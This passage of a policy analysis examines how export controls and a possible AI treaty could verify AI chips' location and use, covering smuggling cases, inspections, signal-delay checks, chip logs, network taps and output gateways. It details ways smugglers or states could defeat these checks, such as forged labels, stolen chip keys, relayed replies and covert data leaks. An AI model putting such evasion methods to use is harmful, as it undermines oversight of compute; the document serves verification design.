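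Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

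If the account is accurate, the December inspection was vulnerable because a sticker could pass as proof that a server was there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the people they meet against a list of names sent in advance, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and test whether the equipment works. The best confirmation would be attestation, in which a switched-on chip proves its identity with a built-in secret key that a replica lacks.

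Inspectors would need to insist on this even for servers in storage, by choosing a few boxes themselves and having the servers inside connected to power. They should also ask why the servers are in storage. A buyer that leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in a warehouse for months is losing money, so an honest one should be able to explain the delay.

### Checking without a visit

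Remote video costs less than sending inspectors. In one version, the operator installs fixed cameras, each in view of at least one other, so that another camera films anyone who tampers with it. The cameras sign their footage with a built-in key and send it over an encrypted link that the auditor controls. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to turn, which rack to open and what code to hold up. The auditor then compares the serial numbers with the inventory.

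International inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq monitored missile-engine test stands remotely. The IAEA also uses laser scanners alongside its cameras, so a cheater would have to deceive two kinds of instrument at once.

The main weakness of video is that software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. Unpredictable instructions make this harder, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate both versions medium. A real feed can also show a fake server, and an auditor watching a screen is less likely than a visitor to notice a disturbed label or a box that weighs too little. Continuous recording may be more valuable than an occasional tour, because the alleged relabelling took place before the inspection and a scheduled video call would not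 have shown it.

Under a random return request, owners would send chips in for inspection instead of hosting a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that each chip was genuine and send it back. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

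Data centres already replace failed chips, so handing some over for inspection need not be very disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. BIS could also lend owners spare chips while it checked theirs. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly because an owner has to produce the chip itself. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to spot a replica or a swapped serial number, so they suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

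The deadline is the weak point because a smuggler who still knew where a chip was might retrieve it in time. Flights from southern China to Singapore take about four hours. Retrieving 50 chips that had gone to different buyers would be much harder than retrieving one, which would be feasible, so sending requests in one large batch would be a better test than spreading the same number over a year.

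### Auditing cloud providers

A forbidden customer can still use a chip that passes all of these checks by accessing it through the cloud. An audit of a cloud provider adds up the computation each customer used. The provider collects its records of which chips it assigned to whom, for how long and at what utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips sustained), and converts them into FLOP. It then totals each customer's jobs, checks the totals against the hours it billed, and reports twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor.

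Avellar and Grunewald give such audits a medium rating. They suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer can divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only a modest amount. The result also depends on the utilisation figure. If the provider assumes 40 per cent without measuring it and the true figure is 20, the total will be double what it should be.

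The proposal predates the remote-access rule of November 2026, which limits a customer's capacity, not its total computation. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know the largest number of chips a customer had available at any one time. Reports twice a year would also come too late to stop a 29-day training run.

### How many chips inspectors must check

As with an opening declaration, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a share d of the chips is missing, and inspectors ask for n of them at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is

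1 − (1 − d)^n.

If a fraction d of the chips is missing, each request has a chance of 1 − d of hitting a chip that is still there, so the chance that inspectors notice nothing after n requests is (1 − d)^n. Raising the chance of finding a gap from the 90 per cent used for the declaration to 95 per cent takes 59 requests instead of 45 if 5 per cent of the chips are missing, and 299 instead of about 230 if 1 per cent are.

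The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock, provided the stock is much larger than the sample. In a country with a million H100s, 59 random checks would probably expose the loss of 5 per cent of them. That is 50,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. If Megaspeed's 50,000 uncatalogued chips were gone, checking seven serial numbers picked at random from its import records would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

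The formula assumes that the sample is random. Inspectors should draw it from the sellers' records and reveal it only when they arrive, since an operator that chooses which racks to show will show full ones. Chips in the same server usually move together, so checking eight chips from one server gives little more evidence than checking one. A clean national sample also does not rule out a gap at an individual operator. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent gap at any one of 200 operators, inspectors would need 59 checks at each, or 11,800 in all.

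It also assumes that inspectors recognise every fake. If the cheater has replaced each missing chip with a replica and inspectors recognise only a share r of the replicas, d in the formula becomes r × d. When they catch one replica in five, a 5 per cent loss is as hard to find as a 1 per cent loss would be if they caught every one, and they need 299 checks again. If they only read stickers and the forged stickers are convincing, r is zero and no number of checks will help. Spending on more thorough tests of each chip may therefore help more than spending on a larger sample.

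Honest operators will sometimes fail too. Suppose an operator replaced 0.45 per cent of its chips in a year, as the supercomputing centre did, and had not yet updated its inventory. A sample of 299 would have about a 74 per cent chance of including at least one replaced chip. A single gap would therefore not be evidence of smuggling by itself.

### What one government can do, and what a treaty could add

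BIS polices exports of many technologies besides chips. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, about a tenth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap, and that the bureau's technology is out of date. They want private auditors, accredited by BIS, to do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. Given the allegation about a "friendly" auditor, such a system should probably prevent the company under inspection from choosing its auditor or replacing one it dislikes.

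Even with more money, BIS would depend on foreign governments for inspections abroad, as it did on Singapore's police when its agents visited Megaspeed. This dependence also limits document tracing and return requests. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would help keep a register that tracked chips through resale. BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs other countries to arrest and extradite them.

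A treaty could require its members to admit inspectors, open resellers' records, report chips that pass through their ports and prosecute smugglers at home. Owners could send the chips that inspectors ask to see to the local office of an international inspectorate, which China would find easier to accept than an American embassy. American data centres would have to comply with the same requests.

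China's own obligations would probably make the most difference. At present a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise restricted chips openly, and a university can list them in a public contract. If China had agreed to outlaw unregistered chips, its police could raid the dealer, and inspectors could ask the university where its chips came from. Smugglers would then have to hide from the authorities in China as well as in the exporting countries, so a treaty may face less private smuggling than American export controls have.

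The known smuggling cases are a less reliable guide to cheating by a government. Those smugglers had to deceive auditors and, at times, the police of the country they worked in. A government that wanted to divert chips could issue genuine papers for false transactions, warn its data centres of visits and tell its police not to investigate. Buyer screening and document tracing would be of little use against it. Inspectors would have to rely on checks that require the chip itself, and on records from sellers and transit countries that the government does not control.

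## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors can sometimes check the chip itself without visiting it. If the chip is switched on and connected to a network, they can send it a message and time the reply. This is called delay-based, or ping-based, location verification.

Satellite positioning would be more precise but less secure. GPS signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, cites researchers who faked them for about $200.

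### From a delay to a distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable random number called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. The server checks the signature against the chip's entry in a register to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If v is that speed and t is the round-trip time, the distance d between chip and server is limited by

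d ≤ v × t / 2.

A round trip of 1 ms means the chip is within 100 km of the server. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can answer a Singapore server that fast. A chip in the nearest parts of southern China, about 2,000 km away, needs at least 20 ms, and more in practice because cables do not run straight and routers add delays.

Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to China and leaves an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in its place. The computer receives the challenge quickly but cannot sign it. It has to forward the challenge to China and wait for the signature, so the reply still takes at least 20 ms.

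A chip's owner can add delay by holding back a reply, but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A slow reply may therefore mean that the chip is far away, the network is congested or the owner is delaying the reply on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply can prove that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow one does not prove that it is in China.

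Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than fibre, so a well-funded cheat could use one to make a chip look closer than it is. The most secure bound therefore uses the speed of light in vacuum, which no signal can exceed. A 1 ms round trip then puts the chip within 150 km, rather than the 100 km calculated from the speed of light in fibre.

That makes little difference in Singapore, since a signal to southern China and back would still take 13 ms. It matters more in Japan. In an IAPS example, a signal takes 4.665 ms to travel one way between a chip in Tokyo and a server in Osaka. At fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China, but at vacuum speed it could be up to 1,400 km away, which is far enough to include Shanghai. After trying the strict bound on real network timings, IAPS thought it might fail to clear chips more than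 half the time even when their owners had reported their location truthfully. Putting servers closer to the chips would fix this.

Verifiers also have to set the deadline late enough to allow for honest replies that are a little slow. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate that each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the deadline lets a cheat add about 100 km of fibre. If chips in Johor normally answer in 1 to 6 ms and the deadline is 6 ms, a smuggler could move them about 500 km further away without missing it, which is still far from China. But if the server were in Seoul, a chip in Qingdao, about 600 km away on the Chinese coast, could meet the same deadline.

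### What tests have shown

Alpay and Alpay tried the method on rented chips, without special firmware or help from the manufacturer. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with registered positions. For a machine containing an Nvidia B200, 169 devices returned timings. One timing was physically impossible, probably because the device's registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 ms, so the machine could be at most 79 km from it.

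The timings placed an older V100, which had fewer devices nearby, only within 270 km of its declared site. In another run, a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia measured its own delays to 30 reference points around the world, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km, too loose to rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy evidently depends on having reference points close to the chip. The tests provide little evidence about cheating, because nobody was trying to deceive the researchers.

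In a design by Rajaraman and colleagues, each chip package contains a 5G radio that communicates with a base station at the data centre. A licensed carrier runs the base station, not the chip's owner. Signals never pass through the owner's computers, which removes a large source of variable delay. In a simulation of this design, the server rejected every reply that a cheat relayed over 300 km of fibre. With ordinary 5G, it could reject every relayed reply only at distances of 2,000 km or more. The simulated base station served one chip and carried no other traffic, and the design would need new chips.

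### Stolen keys

All of this assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, the ordinary computer in Johor can sign the challenges itself, and its replies will look genuine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose instead to identify each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

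Alpay and Alpay built a fingerprint of this kind from how long each part of a chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours of heavy use. But the two chips they told apart were different models, which are easier to distinguish than two B200s. The fingerprint also takes too long to collect. A full snapshot of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to southern China and back more than a hundred times. A cheat might therefore answer the timed challenge from Johor and take the fingerprint from the real chip in China.

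Fingerprints may be more useful to an inspector who has the chip in hand. The random return requests described earlier would also expose a stolen key, because the owner has to present the physical chip and not just its signature.

### What to do about missed replies

Most chips that fail to reply will do so for innocent reasons, but smugglers will claim those reasons too. As Avellar and Grunewald note, the method cannot detect diversion in transit, before anyone has installed and connected the chip. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China at that stage. A treaty would therefore need rules on how long a chip may go without replying, depending on the cause.

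| Situation | What the server receives | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip in transit | Nothing yet | First reply due by a fixed date after shipment; investigate if it does not come |
| Chip in storage | Nothing | Owner declares the warehouse and the period; inspectors choose boxes and switch on the contents |
| Site kept offline for security | Nothing | Regular visits, or a landmark server inside the site |
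| Slow or unreliable network | Late or irregular replies | Use the fastest of many replies; act only on repeated misses |
| Chip broken or retired | Replies that stop | Owner reports it within days and hands over the chip or its remains |
| Key stolen | Normal replies | Missed replies will not reveal it; call in chips at random |

The check must allow for the most extra delay where networks are slow. IAPS found that signals took about as long between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. The check should use the fastest reply because networks can only add delay. A single quick reply proves that the chip was nearby at that moment, even if the other replies were slow.

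Rajaraman and colleagues propose setting the deadline so that an honest chip misses it about once in 1,000 challenges, and flagging any chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000. If misses are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each 1,000 challenges. With hourly challenges, a chip that had disappeared would be flagged within nine hours.

Many misses will have a common cause. A digger that cuts a cable could disconnect 50,000 chips at once, and all of them would reach nine misses the same day. Inspectors should treat this as one incident, give the operator a short time to restore the connection, and send someone to the site if it doesn't.

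Rajaraman and colleagues also want chips to stop automatically when they miss replies. Each good reply would give a chip a short "lease" to keep computing, and a chip whose lease ran out would restart after its next good reply. They chose this over an earlier design that permanently erased a chip's key after one failure, which would eventually have disabled compliant chips.

### Costs, and Nvidia's own tool

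In 2024, IAPS estimated that a system for keeping chips out of restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, assuming a few dozen servers and no new hardware on the chips. Later estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range matches the figures in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which gives 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the highest figure is about the price of 400 H100s in 2025, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

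In a September 2026 report, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified signal delay and physical inspection as the two best ways to verify a chip's location. A companion analysis found signal delay more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. That seems right, since inspectors are needed when signals can't settle where a chip is, such as when it is in storage or its key has been stolen.

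In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that data centre operators could install to monitor their chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include older models.

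Installing the software was voluntary, so a smuggler could decline. Rajaraman and colleagues add that an operator who has installed it can disable or remove it. That is a smaller problem once replies are compulsory, because removing the software would stop the chip's replies and attract attention.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone.

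### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The bill does not prescribe a technology. Companies could use site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says this flexibility protects data centres that operators keep offline. It also says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of a problem. But the flexibility could also weaken the law.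 If the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements alone, the law would do little to deter smugglers who already forge leases and serial-number stickers.

As introduced, the bill gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. According to Transformer, James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, answered that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought a software system might take as little as six months.

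The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed to add it to the same unpassed package as the MATCH Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

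The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed computer chips, recalled that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they told him that of course the company could do it. He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

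Foster has an interest in the bill and nobody has confirmed his account, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe. Someone has probably located real chips in this way, but nobody has published a trial on real chips against a capable owner who was trying to cheat.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that smugglers could route signals through proxy networks or disable the tracking. The first objection is weak when replies are timed, because proxies only add delay. Disabling the tracking would work unless someone follows up on every chip that stops replying, and the Commerce Department may not have the staff to do that. Hoefer also points out, correctly, that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

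The act would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online.

### Who would run the servers under a treaty

China has objected to chips that report where they are. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in mid-2025 over the security of its H20 chips, according to Fortune (2025). The regulators said, citing unnamed American AI experts, that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also mentioned American lawmakers' proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or "kill switches".

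Timing a reply requires neither, but the owner must install firmware from the manufacturer, and a foreign government cannot easily tell whether an update that answers location challenges also does something else. It has more reason to suspect a hidden function when a proposal ties a chip's permission to compute to its location. Under Foster's licences or Rajaraman and colleagues' leases, whoever issues the permission can stop the chip by withholding it. China would probably never accept an American company or agency having that power. A treaty would have a better chance of being accepted if it used location replies only as evidence and left any response to governments.

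A treaty would also need more precise locations than export controls do. For export controls, it is often enough to know that a chip is not in China. Under a treaty that covered Chinese data centres, inspectors would have to establish which declared site a chip was in, and a chip at a hidden site 50 km from a declared one would easily pass a 1 ms test. Inspectors would therefore need a landmark server inside or beside each declared site. Every 10 microseconds of slack in the deadline would then allow about 1 km of extra fibre, so the chip's reply time would have to be very consistent.

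Those servers would be in the country being inspected. IAPS warns that the Chinese military could tamper with landmark servers in China, and a server under the military's control could report false times. China would have the same concern about servers in Virginia. Each side could install its own sealed server in the same room, with both timing the same chips. If their results differed, inspectors would visit. A single server run by an international inspectorate would be simpler, but both sides would have to trust the people who built it.

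The server can check a chip's signatures with a public key, which can't be used to forge them, so nobody outside the chip needs its secret key. But someone could keep a copy of the secret key when the chip is made. Huawei could then sign for a chip that China had moved to a hidden site, and Nvidia could do the same for the United States. To prevent this, new chips could generate their own keys at the packaging plant while inspectors watch and record the public keys in the register.

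Existing chips would need extra hardware. In one design Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor that both sides trust would answer the challenges, and a tamper-proof enclosure would surround it and the AI chip. An attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and mass production and installation another year.

Such a device could also reveal less than Fleet Intelligence does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that it could contact landmark servers without identifying itself, calculate its location, and prove only that it was in a permitted area. A rival that collected years of replies would then learn less from them. But inspectors would have to rely on the device's own calculation, so experts from both sides would need to examine its design and check samples from the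 factory.

The parties could start before such devices exist, in countries like Malaysia and Singapore that host large numbers of American chips. An inspectorate could run landmark servers there and use Nvidia's existing firmware. Neither the United States nor China would have to open its data centres, and both could try to fool the system before deciding whether to rely on it at home.

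## Verifying how chips are used with records from chips and networks

If a treaty only bans exports, inspectors only need to know that no chips are in a forbidden country. If it lets states keep chips on condition that nobody trains a model above a compute threshold, inspectors also need to know how the chips are used. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short account of Scher and Thiergart's report, points out that most chips that run models can also train them. A government may claim that it uses its chips only for inference, and inspectors can't check that claim with serial numbers or signal delays.

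### Four claims and six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues divide the problem into four claims. If all four are true, nobody in the country is using a large number of chips in a forbidden way.

| What inspectors check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as declared | It reports a training run as weather forecasting |
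| Declared work follows the rules | It reports a run honestly and hopes nobody notices that it breaks a rule |
| Declared sites did no other large jobs | It leaves one job out of a site's report |
| No large undeclared sites exist | It builds a hidden data centre |

The third check compares the chip-hours a site can provide with the chip-hours its declared jobs used. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million of them, the other 700,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the efficiency assumed earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million chip-hours, almost ten months of the whole site's work, so inspectors enforcing a high threshold can tolerate many more unaccounted-for chip-hours.

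Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s can complete about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, so the framework might miss runs just above the 10^24 FLOP limit in the strictest draft treaty, even if it worked as intended.

They describe six layers of evidence. The first is security features built into the chips, and the second is network taps, which record data passing between chips. The third combines power meters and similar sensors with re-running part of the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

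Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" because each one, fully built, could support all four claims without the others. Three layers that each miss a violation half the time will all miss it only one time in eight if they fail for unrelated reasons, but could all miss it half the time if they share a weakness. The three layers that rely on people do share a weakness, since a government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched team. The technical layers are less likely to fail together, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

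### Records made by the chip

Chips could record their own activity using three features, some of which manufacturers already sell. The first is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. That software then controls what the chip does, so it could make the chip keep a log. The manufacturer normally gives the approval, but a treaty could transfer that power to another body.

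The second feature is protected execution, which chipmakers call Confidential Computing. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, using keys that the rest of the machine cannot access. A state and inspectors could first read the program that would run the inspectors' test on the state's model. The state would then supply the model in encrypted form, and the inspectors would do the same with the test. The hardware would run only that program and sign the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

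The third is a signed activity log. When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the model's weights and data would be. The system software would compare this declaration with the code and how data moved during the job. In training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their changes to the weights, and the finished weights are the main output. The chip would then sign a certificate linking the result to the code and data that produced it.

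An operator might delete an incriminating certificate, so each chip would also keep a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the count stood at 1,000 and the operator handed over 990 certificates, inspectors would know that ten were missing. They could also add up the chip-hours on the certificates and compare the total with what the site could have supplied.

A complete log would support the first three claims, but the operator of a hidden site would not hand one over. One way to deal with hidden sites is to make chips require a regularly renewed licence. In one scheme, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. States are unlikely to let a rival issue these licences, for the reasons given in the previous section. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the inspected state's own chips could issue them instead, while inspectors monitored all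 communication with those chips. Inspectors would then learn about every licensed chip but could not switch any off.

The hardest part of keeping a log is recognising what a chip is working on. A dishonest operator could disguise a model's weights as harmless data, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Counting operations would be simpler. Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic. But engineers built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design would do the counting on a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, as in the design for location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

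Protected execution has improved since Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet work across several AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between chips and let a remote party verify the whole setup by attestation. This removes one obstacle, but a frontier training run uses thousands of chips in many servers.

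Signed logs have made less progress. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern inference, found no company selling certificates that tie each output to the model and input that produced it. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but those signatures do not cover the whole process.

### Trusting a rival's chip

Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would read logs from chips that the United States had both designed and operated. American inspectors in China would find Nvidia chips, whose design they might trust but which China had held for years, and Huawei chips, which they would have no reason to trust. The chips' owners would fear hidden functions, as they would with location checks.

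The record of such security features is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Chip designers often have to choose between security and speed, and their customers pay for speed. Software updates usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon, so flawed chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

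Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false logs as well as false locations. But if every chip has its own key, a state must extract 10,000 keys to fake the logs of 10,000 chips. Ansari thinks that even a powerful state could not afford to attack thousands of chips one by one, and is more worried about a back door that a designer or factory puts into every chip.

Inspectors could look for back doors by taking a random sample of chips, stripping away the layers one at a time and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. They would compare the pictures with the published design, then search the design for hidden functions. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could work on many copies at once, or examine only the part that handles security. Nvidia and Huawei would have to disclose designs they guard closely.

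Ansari argues that the protection should make cheating cost companies and smugglers more than complying, and should ensure that any tampering by a government leaves traces inspectors can find, but that it need not be perfect. That standard seems achievable for physical attacks on single chips. It is harder to meet when the inspected state designs and makes the chips itself.

### Taps on the cables

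Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both sides can design together and attach to existing chips. A tap would record a random sample of the data passing through a cable, including the small programs that tell each chip what to calculate. Analysts would then re-run some of those programs on trusted machines and check whether the recorded traffic matched the declared job.

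Tapping the links between neighbouring chips would capture the most revealing data, but these links are proprietary and can carry about a terabyte per second. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but their data reveals less. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a small part of the traffic.

Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. The taps also conflict with protected execution, because they cannot read encrypted traffic. To make the traffic readable, an operator would have to share its keys inside a secure facility or turn the encryption off for most work. As chips get better at hiding data from intruders, inspectors will depend more on the chips' own records, so these two layers are less independent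 than they first appear.

### A gateway for everything that leaves the site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would receive hashes of the traffic rather than the traffic itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Once inspectors hold the hashes, the operator can no longer change its account of what went in or out.

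The operator's equipment first decrypts incoming traffic and passes it to a gateway device. The gateway writes random values over the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers. Both sides contribute to these values, and each commits to its share before seeing the other's. The gateway then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because someone could otherwise hide a message in the time between packets. Outgoing traffic goes through the same steps in reverse.

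The gateway also hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to the inspectors along a separate fibre. A passive splitter sends part of the light in that fibre to the operator, who can then confirm that only hashes are leaving. Similar splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks whether it produces the same hash. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

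The hashes could still reveal a model's output if each covered too little text. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, inspectors could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to read the output. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. They estimate that the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. By their estimate, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

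The design works only if all data leaves through the gateway. A hidden radio, a signal sent along the power lines or an employee carrying out a drive would get around it, so inspectors would have to guard the building as well. The secure facility must also be able to repeat the operator's work exactly. At present, small rounding differences can change a model's output, and a cheating operator could hide data in those changes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 busy chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software for it.

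Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too little to export a model but enough for an encryption key or a one-line answer. The gateway also does not stop anyone from training a secret model and using it inside the building. If the model were used to improve AI methods or plan a cyberattack, the valuable result might be a few pages of text. So inspectors would still need to account for the site's chip-hours.

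Cankaya and colleagues have tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have cleaned up network traffic at that speed, and the German stock exchange uses comparable taps to time trades, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. A demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would be more important to test whether experts can smuggle data past the device.

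### Limits on connection speed

The parties could use network equipment to apply the speed limits proposed for new chips to existing ones, instead of working out what the chips have done. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their link to everything else is too slow for a training run shared with other chips and still fast enough to send a model's answers.

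Suppose the outside link carried 10 megabits per second. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second, the group would need only about half the link's capacity to send out its text in compact form. In ordinary training, groups exchange their changes to the model after each of many thousands of steps. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange would take about 31 hours over this link, compared with about three seconds over the 400-gigabit links common in data centres.

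Scher and Thiergart think small modifications to existing equipment would be enough if inspectors can watch the cables, and that inspectors would not need to see any code. The limit on connection speed would cause some inconvenience. Loading a new one-terabyte model would take nine days, so inspectors would have to supervise a faster connection for that, and large scientific simulations might have to run elsewhere.

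Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on connection speed or delay. One of the five is by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although they doubt that such limits will remain useful as developers learn to train over slower links.

### Training over slow links

With these training methods, sites communicate less often and send less data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps dozens of steps, then compresses its changes and sends them to be averaged with those from the other sites. With 150-fold compression, the 31-hour exchange would take about 12 minutes.

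The largest published run of this type produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run compressed its data exchanges 146-fold with little loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training.

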